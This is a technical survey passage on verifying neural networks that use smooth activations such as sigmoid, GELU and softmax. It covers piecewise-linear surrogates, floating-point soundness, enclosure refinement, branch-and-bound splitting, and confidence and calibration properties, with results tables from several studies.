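A designer who controls the deployed network can skip the comparison and deploy the surrogate itself. Piecewise-linear activations are already common on small chips, for reasons unrelated to verification. Qian and colleagues run their traffic predictor, which uses hard-tanh and hard-sigmoid, on a reconfigurable chip with few resources. Smooth functions would need a lookup table with 256 entries, while hard-tanh needs two comparators and takes up five of the chip's basic logic units.

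In encrypted computation, the designer has to deploy the polynomial surrogate, because the scheme in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* supports only addition, multiplication and rearrangement of values. The study also shows that choosing a surrogate's range from sample data can fail, because a high-degree polynomial grows very quickly outside its range and corrupts the result. This happened for 5% of unaltered handwritten digits from a different dataset. For one CIFAR-10 network, it happened with slightly rotated and noisy versions of 47% of the images. Replacing the sampled ranges with proved ones eliminated these failures, though the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 75.1% instead of 77.3%. A piecewise-linear surrogate's error grows more slowly outside its range, because its last segment continues in a straight line, but the designer still has to verify the version that runs,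 including its behaviour at the ends of the range.

Deployment is not open to everyone. An outside auditor, for example, cannot replace the network under audit.

### From real numbers to computer arithmetic

Even when the surrogate is the deployed network, a proof about it usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while the hardware rounds. Qian and colleagues' hard-sigmoid shows how much this can matter. Their chip stores numbers in eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so every value is a multiple of 1/16 and the usual slope of 1/6 is not available. The nearest available slope is 3/16, but they use 1/8 because dividing by 8 takes only a bit shift. The output is also a multiple of 1/16, so the ramp becomes a staircase, which they can store as a table with 14 entries. A proof about the ordinary hard-sigmoid may therefore not hold for this function.

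Most networks use floating-point arithmetic, in which the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more bit than the format has, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so one input can have several possible outputs.

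Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They prove that standard bounding methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave in a particular computing environment, and these misled every verifier they tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented counterexamples to the results of two verifiers.

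For an untampered network, the gap is usually small, and a transfer argument can account for it. Under a textbook bound, adding n products in any order gives an error of at most about n · u · S, where S is the sum of their absolute values and u is the relative rounding error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. With 1,000 products and S = 100, the error is at most about 0.006. The layer recursion can propagate this error like any other. The bound also reveals cancellation like that in the 2⁵³ example, where S is so large that the permitted error exceeds 1. It assumes that the software computes plain sums and that no number overflows. In half precision, u is about 8,000 times larger, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

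Fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a possible solution, is easier to reason about. Additions are exact unless they overflow, so their order does not matter, and rounding happens only at known places. Rounding to the nearest 1/16 changes a value by at most 1/32. In the earlier example with two hidden layers and norms of 2, rounding every pre-activation and output changes the final outputs by at most 0.22, so a classification needs a margin above 0.44. That is far more than the 0.012 margin needed for a close fit to GELU. When rounding is this coarse, the arithmetic can matter more than the choice of activation, and a designer may do better to verify the rounded network directly, as a step function.

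## Enclosing the smooth activation between piecewise-linear bounds

A transfer argument needs a proof about the surrogate and a separate bound on how far the smooth network can differ from it. An enclosure puts both into one verification problem. Instead of replacing the activation g with a single piecewise-linear curve, the verifier uses a lower and an upper one,

g_low(z) ≤ g(z) ≤ g_up(z) for every z in the neuron's range,

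and allows the neuron to output any value between them. The smooth network's own computation is always among those allowed. If none of them violates the property, the smooth network satisfies it too, and no spare margin is necessary. A violation is less conclusive, because it may depend on an output that lies between the bounds but not on the curve. The counterexample is then spurious.

### From boxes to a curve with an error term

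Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, were among the first to verify networks this way. They cut the sigmoid's input range into intervals of equal width p. Because the sigmoid never decreases, its values on an interval lie between its values at the two ends, so one box per interval is enough to cover the curve. HySAT, a solver for mixed logical and arithmetic constraints, then searched for a violation. If it found a spurious one, they reduced p and tried again. They also used spurious counterexamples to correct the network's misbehaviour automatically.

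Boxes enclose the sigmoid loosely. Near the origin its slope is 1/4, so a box of width p is about p/4 high. Keeping every box on [−7, 7] below a height of 0.01 takes about 350 intervals of equal width. Even with the best choice of widths, it takes about 100, because the sigmoid rises by almost 1 in total. A band of the same height around a sloped piecewise-linear fit needs only about eight segments.

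Flat steps still suit some solvers. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), Li and colleagues bound the activation with one staircase below it and one above. GELU is not monotone, but they show that any activation of bounded steepness is the difference of two non-decreasing functions, which can be bounded separately.

The simplest sloped enclosure takes a fitted curve ĝ with approximation error ε and adds a free error variable r for each neuron:

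y = ĝ(z) + r, with −ε ≤ r ≤ ε.

Schwartz and colleagues encode their networks this way. Since ĝ is a sum of ReLUs, the result is a ReLU network with one extra bounded variable per neuron. MILP solvers accept such variables directly, as do logic-based verifiers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou. Tools that propagate linear bounds need some changes to propagate the errors as well.

This encoding can prove everything that the layer recursion and the 2e rule can. By the same recursion, every computation it allows has logits within e of the surrogate's, so a surrogate margin above 2e leaves a positive margin in all of them. The encoding can also prove more, because the solver keeps track of errors that cancel. If a neuron adds its output to both the correct logit and a rival with equal weight, its error r shifts both equally and leaves the margin unchanged. The recursion discards such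 cancellations in the hidden layers. The encoding also simplifies the choice of range, because if the verifier includes the error variables when it computes each neuron's range, that range covers the smooth network's pre-activations.

A band of constant width is looser than necessary where the fit is nearly exact. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* instead extends a fitted curve into separate lower and upper envelopes and derives straight-line bounds from them.

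### Refining where the counterexample is wrong

Reducing a width shared by every neuron adds cases throughout the network, including at neurons unrelated to the failed proof. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, refine only the neurons whose values in a counterexample don't match the actual activation function.

They wanted to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer under changes such as fog or shear, which no simple formula describes. They trained a generator that alters an image according to eight extra numbers, then fed its output to the classifier. The property to verify is that the classifier answers correctly for every setting of the eight numbers up to a size δ. A proof therefore covers only the alterations that the generator can produce. The generator's hidden layers use ReLU, but its last layer has a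 sigmoid for every pixel value, 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The method repeats the following steps:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines over its pre-activation range.
2. Ask Marabou whether the property holds for the enclosure. Marabou treats the ReLUs exactly. If it finds a proof, the property holds for the real network.
3. If Marabou finds a violation instead, it returns a value for every neuron. For each sigmoid, compare the returned output q with the true output σ(p) at the returned pre-activation p. If they all agree, the counterexample is real.
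4. Where they disagree, add a bound with two segments that passes through the true point (p, σ(p)) and excludes (p, q).
5. Return to step 2.

The first round adds at most 30 bounds, and the limit doubles in each later round. Running the real network on the returned input is also worthwhile, because that input may violate the property even if some of the returned intermediate values are wrong.

### Why two segments are enough

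Suppose q is too low. The new constraint is y ≥ h(z), where

h(z) = σ(p) + β(z − p) for z ≤ p

h(z) = σ(p) + γ(z − p) for z > p.

At z = p the constraint requires y ≥ σ(p), which excludes q for any slopes. The slopes only have to keep h on or below the sigmoid everywhere else. Setting β = 1/4 and γ = 0 always works, because the sigmoid never falls below σ(p) to the right of p, and to the left it cannot drop faster than its maximum slope, 1/4. If q is too high, the same argument works with the two slopes exchanged. Wu and colleagues choose tighter slopes, mostly from tangents and chords, and prove that they are valid.

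One straight line is not always a tight enough bound. On the range from 0 to 4, the sigmoid bends downwards, so any line that meets the curve inside the range rises above it on at least one side. The best lower line is the chord between the endpoints, which allows an output as low as 0.741 at z = 2, where the true value is 0.881. If Marabou returns that point, the refinement replaces the chord with two shorter chords that meet at (2, 0.881), which reduces the largest gap below the curve from 0.141 to 0.041.

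The new bound has a corner at p, so the solver may have to split there, as it does at a ReLU. Where the sigmoid is convex over the whole range, a single tangent excludes a point below the curve without a split.

### What refinement gained

For each of 100 images, Wu and colleagues increased δ in steps of 0.02 and recorded the largest value they could prove within 20 minutes. They tested six generator-classifier pairs on sheared digits and four on CIFAR-10 images altered by fog. The table averages their results over the pairs. The times are for proofs at the largest δ each method reached.

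| Method | Largest δ, digits | Seconds, digits | Largest δ, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, no search | 0.091 | not reported | 0.162 |
| Straight lines, ReLUs split exactly | 0.124 | 37 | 0.212 |
| Two-segment bounds from the start | 0.120 | 112 | not tested |
| Three-segment bounds from the start | 0.118 | 136 | not tested |
| Bounds added by refinement | 0.136 | 144 | 0.227 |

Refinement gave the largest provable δ for every pair, but most of the improvement over straight lines alone came from splitting the ReLUs. Refining the sigmoids as well added another 5% to 13%. Refinement took only 0.6 to 4.5 rounds on average, so the straight lines were already sufficient for many images.

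Adding finer bounds to every sigmoid at the start did worse than using straight lines with exact ReLU splitting on five of the six pairs, and going from two segments to three improved only one pair. Wu and colleagues describe the approach as much slower than refinement. Their timings are more mixed, but they are hard to compare because the runs with up-front bounds verified smaller perturbations. The number of extra cases probably explains the poor results. If each of 784 sigmoids has an upper and a lower bound with one corner each, there are 1,568 places to split, most of them irrelevant to the property. The bounds also had evenly spaced corners, which fit a sigmoid poorly.

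Refinement can also start from a tighter enclosure. PRIMA, an earlier method, bounds groups of neurons jointly instead of one at a time. Wu and colleagues compared PRIMA alone with PRIMA followed by refinement on four sigmoid networks that classify digits, using 100 test images and a limit of 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Proved by PRIMA | With refinement | Average seconds, PRIMA | Average seconds, with refinement |
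|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 52 | 65 | 107 | 120 |
| 9×100 | 57 | 96 | 136 | 324 |
| 6×200 | 65 | 75 | 198 | 261 |
| ConvSmall | 56 | 63 | 101 | 158 |

In the first three names, the numbers are layers and neurons per layer. The largest gain is on the 9×100 network, from 57 to 96 verified images, but at least four of those 96 proofs must be false. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* reports that at most 92 of the images can be robust, because the network misclassifies the other eight either as they are or under attack. The gains on the other networks, of 7 to 13 images, are more plausible.

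The refinement method is sound in theory, so the false proofs probably come from the software. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found such errors by training networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby. A verifier that reports one of these networks as robust around a planted counterexample must have a bug. The version of Marabou from the 2023 competition falsely reported proofs for all ten queries with planted counterexamples on one tanh network and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, Gurobi, but did not find the exact cause. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh network and no longer supported the transformers. It is not known whether the same bug affected the 9×100 result.

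Such bugs can also arise without smooth activations. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported false proofs on two ReLU networks because a library they share mishandled average pooling. The developers have since fixed the bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind, but the benchmark's networks use only ReLU, so it does not test the code that encloses smooth activations.

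### Splitting the range instead of adding bounds

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* introduces GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB encloses every nonlinear operation between straight lines, not piecewise-linear bounds with corners. It substitutes these lines backwards through the network, from the output to the input, to get a lower bound on the margin that is affine in the input. The minimum of this bound over a box is easy to compute. If the minimum is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GenBaB chooses a neuron, splits its pre-activation range in two, and draws new lines for each half.

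For a sigmoid between 0 and 4, splitting the interval at 2 gives the same two lower chords as the refinement example and also tightens the upper lines. Each subproblem still has no corners, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

A smooth function has many sensible places to cut, not just one like a ReLU. GenBaB chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two halves. It calculates these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges, once per model, which took 49 seconds for sigmoid and 82 for GELU. To choose which neuron to cut, it estimates how much each possible cut would raise the final bound, reusing linear bounds saved from the first pass. On a small GELU network, a version that cut at the midpoint and used a rougher estimate solved 64 queries. Using GenBaB's estimate raised this to 74, and adding its cutting points raised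 it to 82.

The next table compares GenBaB with the same verifier without splitting, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each image pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its range. The queries exclude images that a simple bounding method could verify and images with known adversarial examples. The time limit was 300 seconds.

| Networks | Queries | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
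| Sigmoid, 4×100 | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 6×200 | 100 | 39 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4×100 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6×100 | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GELU, 4×100 | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU, 4×500 | 100 | 27 | 39 |
| Four vision transformers, 1 or 2 layers | 300 | 22 | 242 |

GenBaB also raised the number of proofs on a small GELU ResNet from 24 to 74. The gains depend on the size of the region. When pixels could change by 8 levels, splitting raised the number of proofs from 16 to 37 on the 4×100 sigmoid network, but only from 34 to 35 on the GELU network.

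The large gain on the transformers provides little evidence about smooth activations. These models use ReLU in their feedforward layers, and splitting only the ReLUs proved 235 of the 300 queries. Splitting the other operations as well, including the exponentials and divisions in softmax, proved only seven more.

On the digit classifiers that Wu and colleagues used, GenBaB verified 71 images for the 6×100 network, 83 for 6×200 and 92 for ConvSmall, compared with 65, 75 and 63 for refinement. On the 9×100 network it verified 62, no more than it did without splitting. Its developers suggest that the initial bounds were too loose for splitting to tighten them enough, possibly because the network was not trained for robustness.

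These results weaken the case for verifying a surrogate when the deployed network is smooth. GenBaB's proofs apply directly to the smooth network, so they need no transfer argument. A surrogate close enough for a transfer argument could need 20 or more segments for each of several hundred neurons, whereas GenBaB splits ranges only as the proof requires. No study discussed here tests both approaches on the same smooth network, so a surrogate might still do better on some properties with small margins. A designer who can deploy a ReLU network has a different reason to do so, because an exact verifier is guaranteed to settle every question about it.

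### Better straight lines

Tighter lines reduce the need for splitting, but the lines closest to each curve do not always give the tightest bounds on the network's output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* gives a small example with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons, where the property to prove is that the margin stays positive. Lines chosen to minimise the area around each sigmoid bounded the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, which doesn't prove the property because the lower bound is negative. Tangents at the ends of the range enclosed a larger area but proved the property, with bounds of 0.177 and 5.817. Across 20 trained networks, none of three published methods for choosing the lines was always the best.

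A verifier can adjust the lines for each query instead of committing to one rule. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) derives a formula for the height of a tangent to the sigmoid given its slope. The slope is then the only adjustable number for each line, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the highest final bound. Every slope within the permitted limits gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound, though less precise, if the verifier stops early.

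### When the process is guaranteed to end

Verification with enclosures is sound but not guaranteed to return an answer, because the verifier can always refine an enclosure further. Wu and colleagues' soundness proof does not show that their refinement loop ends. Each round excludes one spurious counterexample, but the next may lie very close to it.

The inequality from the first section, σ(x) + σ(−x) ≥ 1, holds with equality for every x. But if each sigmoid has an error variable of size up to ε around a symmetric fit, the solver can prove only that the sum is at least 1 − 2ε. This lower bound is 0.978 for the five-segment fit, and adding segments brings it closer to 1 without reaching it.

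A positive margin restores termination under a few conditions. Suppose a sigmoid network has two hidden layers and its three weight matrices each have infinity-norm 2. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so by the layer recursion, if every returned neuron value is within η of the true sigmoid, each logit is off by at most 3η and the margin by at most 6η. If the true margin is at least 0.06 everywhere, any spurious counterexample must therefore contain a neuron that is off by at least 0.01.

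Suppose each round refines the neuron with the largest error, using slopes between 0 and 1/4. After a refinement at p, the remaining error in that direction at a nearby point z is at most |z − p|/4. The same neuron can therefore be off by 0.01 in the same direction again only at a point at least 0.04 from p. A pre-activation range of width 8 can contain at most 201 such points, so the loop must end. This argument does not cover the exact method of Wu and colleagues, because their slopes can exceed 1/4.

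The same reasoning applies to a property that clearly fails. If the solver returns the lowest-margin input each time, and someone runs the smooth network on it, the errors eventually become small enough that this run reveals the violation.

In practice nobody knows the margin beforehand, but a user can choose a tolerance. The verifier refines the bounds until the remaining error is smaller than the tolerance, then reports either a proof or an input that comes within the tolerance of violating the property. A finite search is then certain to reach an answer, though it may still take far too long. The NP-completeness theorem of Bournez and colleagues, which also covers softplus and arctan, addresses this kind of question.

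## Softmax at the output

Sigmoid and GELU each have a single input, so their enclosures can handle one neuron at a time. Softmax takes all of a classifier's logits at once. At the output, this is often not a problem because many properties of the probabilities can be restated exactly as properties of the logits. Approximation is needed when a property sets a threshold on a probability and there are three or more classes, or when it involves an average of probabilities.

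### Properties that need no approximation

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the logits and p₁, …, pₙ the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so that pᵢ > pⱼ exactly when uᵢ > uⱼ, because the exponential function is increasing and all the probabilities have the same denominator. Local robustness, top-1 equivalence and claims such as "the correct class is always among the top three" depend only on this order, so a verifier can check them on the logits and ignore softmax.

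Ratios of probabilities are also simple. The denominator cancels, which leaves

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

Under softmax, class i is at least ten times as probable as class j exactly when uᵢ − uⱼ ≥ ln 10 ≈ 2.30. This constraint is linear, so an exact verifier for ReLU networks can determine whether it always holds.

With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid: p₁ = σ(u₁ − u₂). Since the sigmoid is increasing, p₁ ≥ κ exactly when

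u₁ − u₂ ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ)).

A confidence threshold of 0.9 becomes a logit difference of 2.20, and a threshold of 0.99 becomes 4.60.

### A threshold with three or more classes

With more classes, pᵢ ≥ κ means that exp(uᵢ) is at least κ times the sum of all the exponentials. Moving the exp(uᵢ) term to the left gives

(1 − κ) exp(uᵢ) ≥ κ Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(uⱼ),

and taking logarithms gives

uᵢ − LSEⱼ≠ᵢ(uⱼ) ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ)).

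LSE (log-sum-exp) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The right-hand side is the same as with two classes, except that the LSE of all the rivals' logits replaces the single rival's logit. LSE behaves like a smoothed maximum. For rival logits of 0 and −5 it is 0.007, barely above the larger logit, while for two rival logits of 0 it is 0.69.

This constraint is not linear because it contains log-sum-exp. Log-sum-exp is convex, so the logits with pᵢ ≥ κ form a convex set, but those with pᵢ ≤ κ generally do not. A search for an input with high confidence is therefore easier to encode than a search for one with low confidence.

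### A maximum and a fitted sigmoid

In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) use such a threshold to define global robustness. If an input's confidence, its highest softmax probability, exceeds κ, then any input within a distance ε of it must get the same class. Without the threshold, only a classifier that gives every input the same class could satisfy the definition, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Their fairness property is similar, but applies to pairs of inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender.

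Both properties concern pairs of inputs, so they give the verifier Marabou two copies of the network and constrain how far apart the inputs can be. Marabou supports maximums but not log-sum-exp. Let m be the largest of the n − 1 rival logits. The sum of the rivals' exponentials is at least exp(m) and at most (n − 1) exp(m), so their log-sum-exp lies between m and m + ln(n − 1). Since pᵢ = σ(uᵢ − LSEⱼ≠ᵢ(uⱼ)), it follows that

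σ(uᵢ − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ σ(uᵢ − m).

The method uses the lower bound as the approximate confidence and replaces the sigmoid with a 35-segment fit whose error is at most 0.005. About eight well-placed segments would achieve the same error.

The lower bound in the published paper has a sign error. It adds ln(n − 1) instead of subtracting it. With three equal logits, each class has a probability of 1/3. Subtracting ln 2 gives σ(−ln 2) = 1/3, which is exact, but adding it gives σ(ln 2) = 2/3, which cannot be a lower bound. The same error appears in the definition of the approximate softmax, but the proof of the error bound uses the correct sign.

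To derive that bound, let α = exp(m − uᵢ), which is at most 1 when class i has the highest logit. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is

1/(1 + α) − 1/(1 + (n − 1)α) = (n − 2) / (n + 1/α + (n − 1)α).

The denominator is smallest when 1/α = (n − 1)α, that is, when α = 1/√(n − 1). It then equals n + 2√(n − 1), which is (√(n − 1) + 1)², so the largest possible gap is

b = (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

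This is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. For a thousand classes it is 0.94, which makes the bound almost useless. The sigmoid fit adds at most 0.01 in each case.

### What the error does to the guarantee

An input's approximate confidence can be lower than its real confidence by up to b. To prove a property for all inputs with confidence above κ, the solver must therefore check every input whose approximate confidence exceeds κ − b. For κ = 0.9, this cut-off is 0.73 with three classes and 0.4 with ten. With ten classes, the proof therefore fails if the network violates the property at a confidence of 0.5, even if it never does so above 0.9.

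The soundness theorem of Athavale and colleagues also requires the approximate confidence to exceed one half. With ten classes, κ − b is below one half for every κ, so the theorem never covers all the inputs that the solver has to check. Some of the inputs it misses have high real confidence. For example, if one class has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, then α = 1/9 and the approximate confidence is exactly one half.

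The proof uses this condition to show that the approximate and real networks choose the same class, but the condition appears to be unnecessary. Only the class with the highest logit has a positive value of uᵢ − m, so any strictly increasing fit to the sigmoid gives that class the highest approximate probability. Removing the condition would extend the theorem to more classes but not make the approximation tighter.

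### Credit risk and reoffending

The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 50 neurons. One predicts credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 people, and another predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The credit network has two outputs, so b is zero, while the COMPAS network has three. The table gives the fairness results.

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
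|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

A 45-second binary search found that the credit network is globally robust above a confidence of 0.75. Networks trained on COMPAS, income and law-school data are globally robust above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

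The COMPAS fairness proof is a weak guarantee because it covers only predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, by a network that is 74% accurate. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on a counterexample, its actual confidence was 96.9%, and they concluded that only thresholds between 96.9% and 99.9% remain undecided.

These two results are hard to reconcile with the described procedure, in which a proof for 0.999 requires a search down to 0.828. With three classes, a real confidence of 0.969 implies an approximate confidence of at least 0.93, even after allowing for the sigmoid fit, so that search should have found this counterexample. The solver probably used a higher cut-off, in which case whether the proof is valid depends on which version of the bound the code contains.

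### Dropping the sigmoid

The verifier does not need the sigmoid fit if the threshold is fixed in advance. It can instead require uᵢ − m ≥ ln(κ/(1 − κ)), the margin condition that Teuber and colleagues use for δ-top-1 equivalence. This is one linear constraint per rival, and the verifier does not have to lower the threshold by b.

The condition also lets in some inputs with lower confidence. Confidence is lowest when all the rivals tie, where it equals κ / (κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)). The table compares this minimum with the lowest confidence the fitted version has to check, ignoring the error of the sigmoid fit.

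| Classes | Fitted version, κ = 0.9 | Logit differences, κ = 0.9 | Fitted version, κ = 0.99 | Logit differences, κ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The simpler condition is at least as tight as the fitted version at every threshold, and its error vanishes as κ approaches 1. Teuber and colleagues prove that its largest error equals b, the amount the fitted version subtracts regardless of the threshold.

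A verifier could tighten it further without adding any cases. Because log-sum-exp is convex, it lies on or above each of its tangent planes. The tangent at equal rivals shows that any input with confidence of at least κ also satisfies

uᵢ − (average rival logit) ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1).

With three classes and κ = 0.9, adding this one constraint raises the lowest admitted confidence from 0.82 to 0.88. With ten classes, the increase is only from 0.50 to 0.53, so the verifier would need more planes. It could add them wherever a spurious counterexample appears, as in the refinement of sigmoids. None of the studies discussed here uses this approach.

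### Confidence in larger networks

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues combined the logit-difference condition with differential zonotopes in a tool called TwoSafe. TwoSafe represents each coordinate of the two inputs as a shared value plus a separate offset of up to ε/2, so the inputs can differ by at most ε. It then tracks the difference between the two runs through the network, as VeryDiff does for two different networks.

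A weaker, two-sided property requires the predicted classes to agree only if the network's confidence is above κ on both inputs. Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and a small change to the image changes the prediction to a cat with 60% confidence. This violates the one-sided property at κ = 0.8 but not the two-sided one. The weaker property suits a system that sends low-confidence predictions to a person.

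The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network within two hours. The tests on ACAS Xu covered thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99, and those on the other two networks also covered 0.8 and 0.9.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 in 0.7 s | 0.8 in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 in 6,742 s | 0.6 in 6,914 s |
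| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 in 1.4 s | 0.6 in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 in 2.5 s | 0.9 in 11 s |

The 2024 method proved none of these. It ran out of memory on the activity network, and all its counterexamples to properties that TwoSafe had proved were spurious. Athavale and colleagues blame the softmax approximation and say its error can reach 0.40 for five classes, although the formula gives 0.33. The two methods treat both softmax and the network differently, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

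If no input reaches the confidence threshold, any such proof is vacuous: the property is true but guarantees nothing. TwoSafe found inputs that reach the threshold for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may be vacuous. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) presents a related tool that computes the lowest confidence above which a network is robust to a given perturbation, so the user does not have to guess a threshold.

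### When the probabilities themselves matter

The conversions to logits fail when a system averages the probabilities of several networks. Such a deep ensemble often gives better uncertainty estimates than one network, but its average probability is not a function of any single logit difference, so the verifier has to bound softmax itself.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive bounds for this purpose. A convex solver can find the global optimum if the allowed points form a convex set, so the lower bound on each probability must be a convex function of the logits and the upper bound a concave one. Straight lines are both, which is why earlier methods used them. Those methods write p₁ = 1/q, where

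q = 1 + exp(u₂ − u₁) + … + exp(uₙ − u₁),

enclose each exponential and the reciprocal between lines, and combine the results. The error of the first step then carries over into the second.

Wei and colleagues keep any function that already curves the right way and replace only the others with chords. For example, p₁ = exp(r) with r = −ln q, and r is concave in the logits because ln q is a log-sum-exp. For the upper bound they therefore keep r exactly and replace only the outer exponential with its chord. If p₁ lies between a and c over the given range of logits, this gives

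p₁ ≤ a + (c − a)(r − ln a) / (ln c − ln a).

The next table gives the value of each bound for two classes whose logit difference can vary between −2 and 2. Each value is for equal logits, where the true probability is 0.5.

| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Convex, from exponentials and a reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Convex, from log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

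The straight-line upper bound is even looser than the constant one here. Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always the tightest of the three that vary with the logits. They prove the corresponding result for the lower bound only for two classes, and with more classes either convex lower bound can be tighter.

They used these bounds to calculate a limit on how bad an ensemble's uncertainty estimates can become under attack. Each ensemble had five networks, and each pixel could change by up to 4/256 of its range. They measured the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the correct class's probability, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Lower is better for both. The table gives averages over 100 test images.

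| Images and score | Without an attack | Worst case, straight lines | Worst case, best convex bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, log-likelihood | 0.105 | 0.726 | 0.690 |
| Digits, Brier | 0.048 | 0.417 | 0.403 |
| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood | 1.538 | 3.087 | 2.940 |
| CIFAR-10, Brier | 0.690 | 1.367 | 1.324 |

The convex bounds lowered the worst case by 3% to 5%, but the time per image rose from 11 to 92 seconds for digits and from 20 to 95 for CIFAR-10. A solver designed for these problems might be faster. Relaxing the ReLUs to triangles without branching also loosened the result, so a better softmax bound can remove only part of the slack.

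The gains were larger for some networks with softmax inside attention layers. Tools that propagate linear bounds cannot use curved ones, so Wei and colleagues took tangent planes to their convex bounds, which linearizes them once, at the end, instead of at every step. On a digit classifier with 99% accuracy, the share of images proved robust at 4/256 rose from 42% to 71%. On a medium-sized classifier at 5/256, it rose from 30% to 72%. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 points.

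### Calibration under attack

High confidence is informative only if the network is calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can damage calibration without changing any predicted class. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. For an ImageNet classifier, changing pixels by up to 2/255 raised this error from 3.7% to 47.2%. With adversarial training, the largest increase for changes of that size was from 9.0% to 13.5%.

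To bound the worst case, Emde and colleagues start from a guaranteed range for each input's confidence, from l to h, and a guarantee that the class cannot change. For a version of the Brier score that uses only the top class, a correct prediction then contributes (1 − l)² in the worst case, and a wrong one contributes h². For example, a correct prediction whose confidence cannot fall below 0.7 contributes at most 0.09.

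The calibration error is harder to bound, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another group and change the averages of both groups. Emde and colleagues express the assignment to groups as a mixed-integer program, but their solver only approximates the program's maximum, so the result is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

Their confidence ranges come from randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. For a small ReLU network, an exact verifier could compute the lower limits instead. If it proves that the top logit exceeds every other logit by at least g throughout a region, the confidence there is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1) exp(−g)).

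## Replacing softmax inside attention

A verifier can often drop the softmax at a classifier's output and work with the logits, but it cannot drop the softmax inside a transformer because later computations use its values. Piecewise-linear replacements exist and reduce accuracy only slightly. However, the network still multiplies signals by one another, so verifiers that handle only linear pieces cannot verify most of these transformers.

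### How attention works

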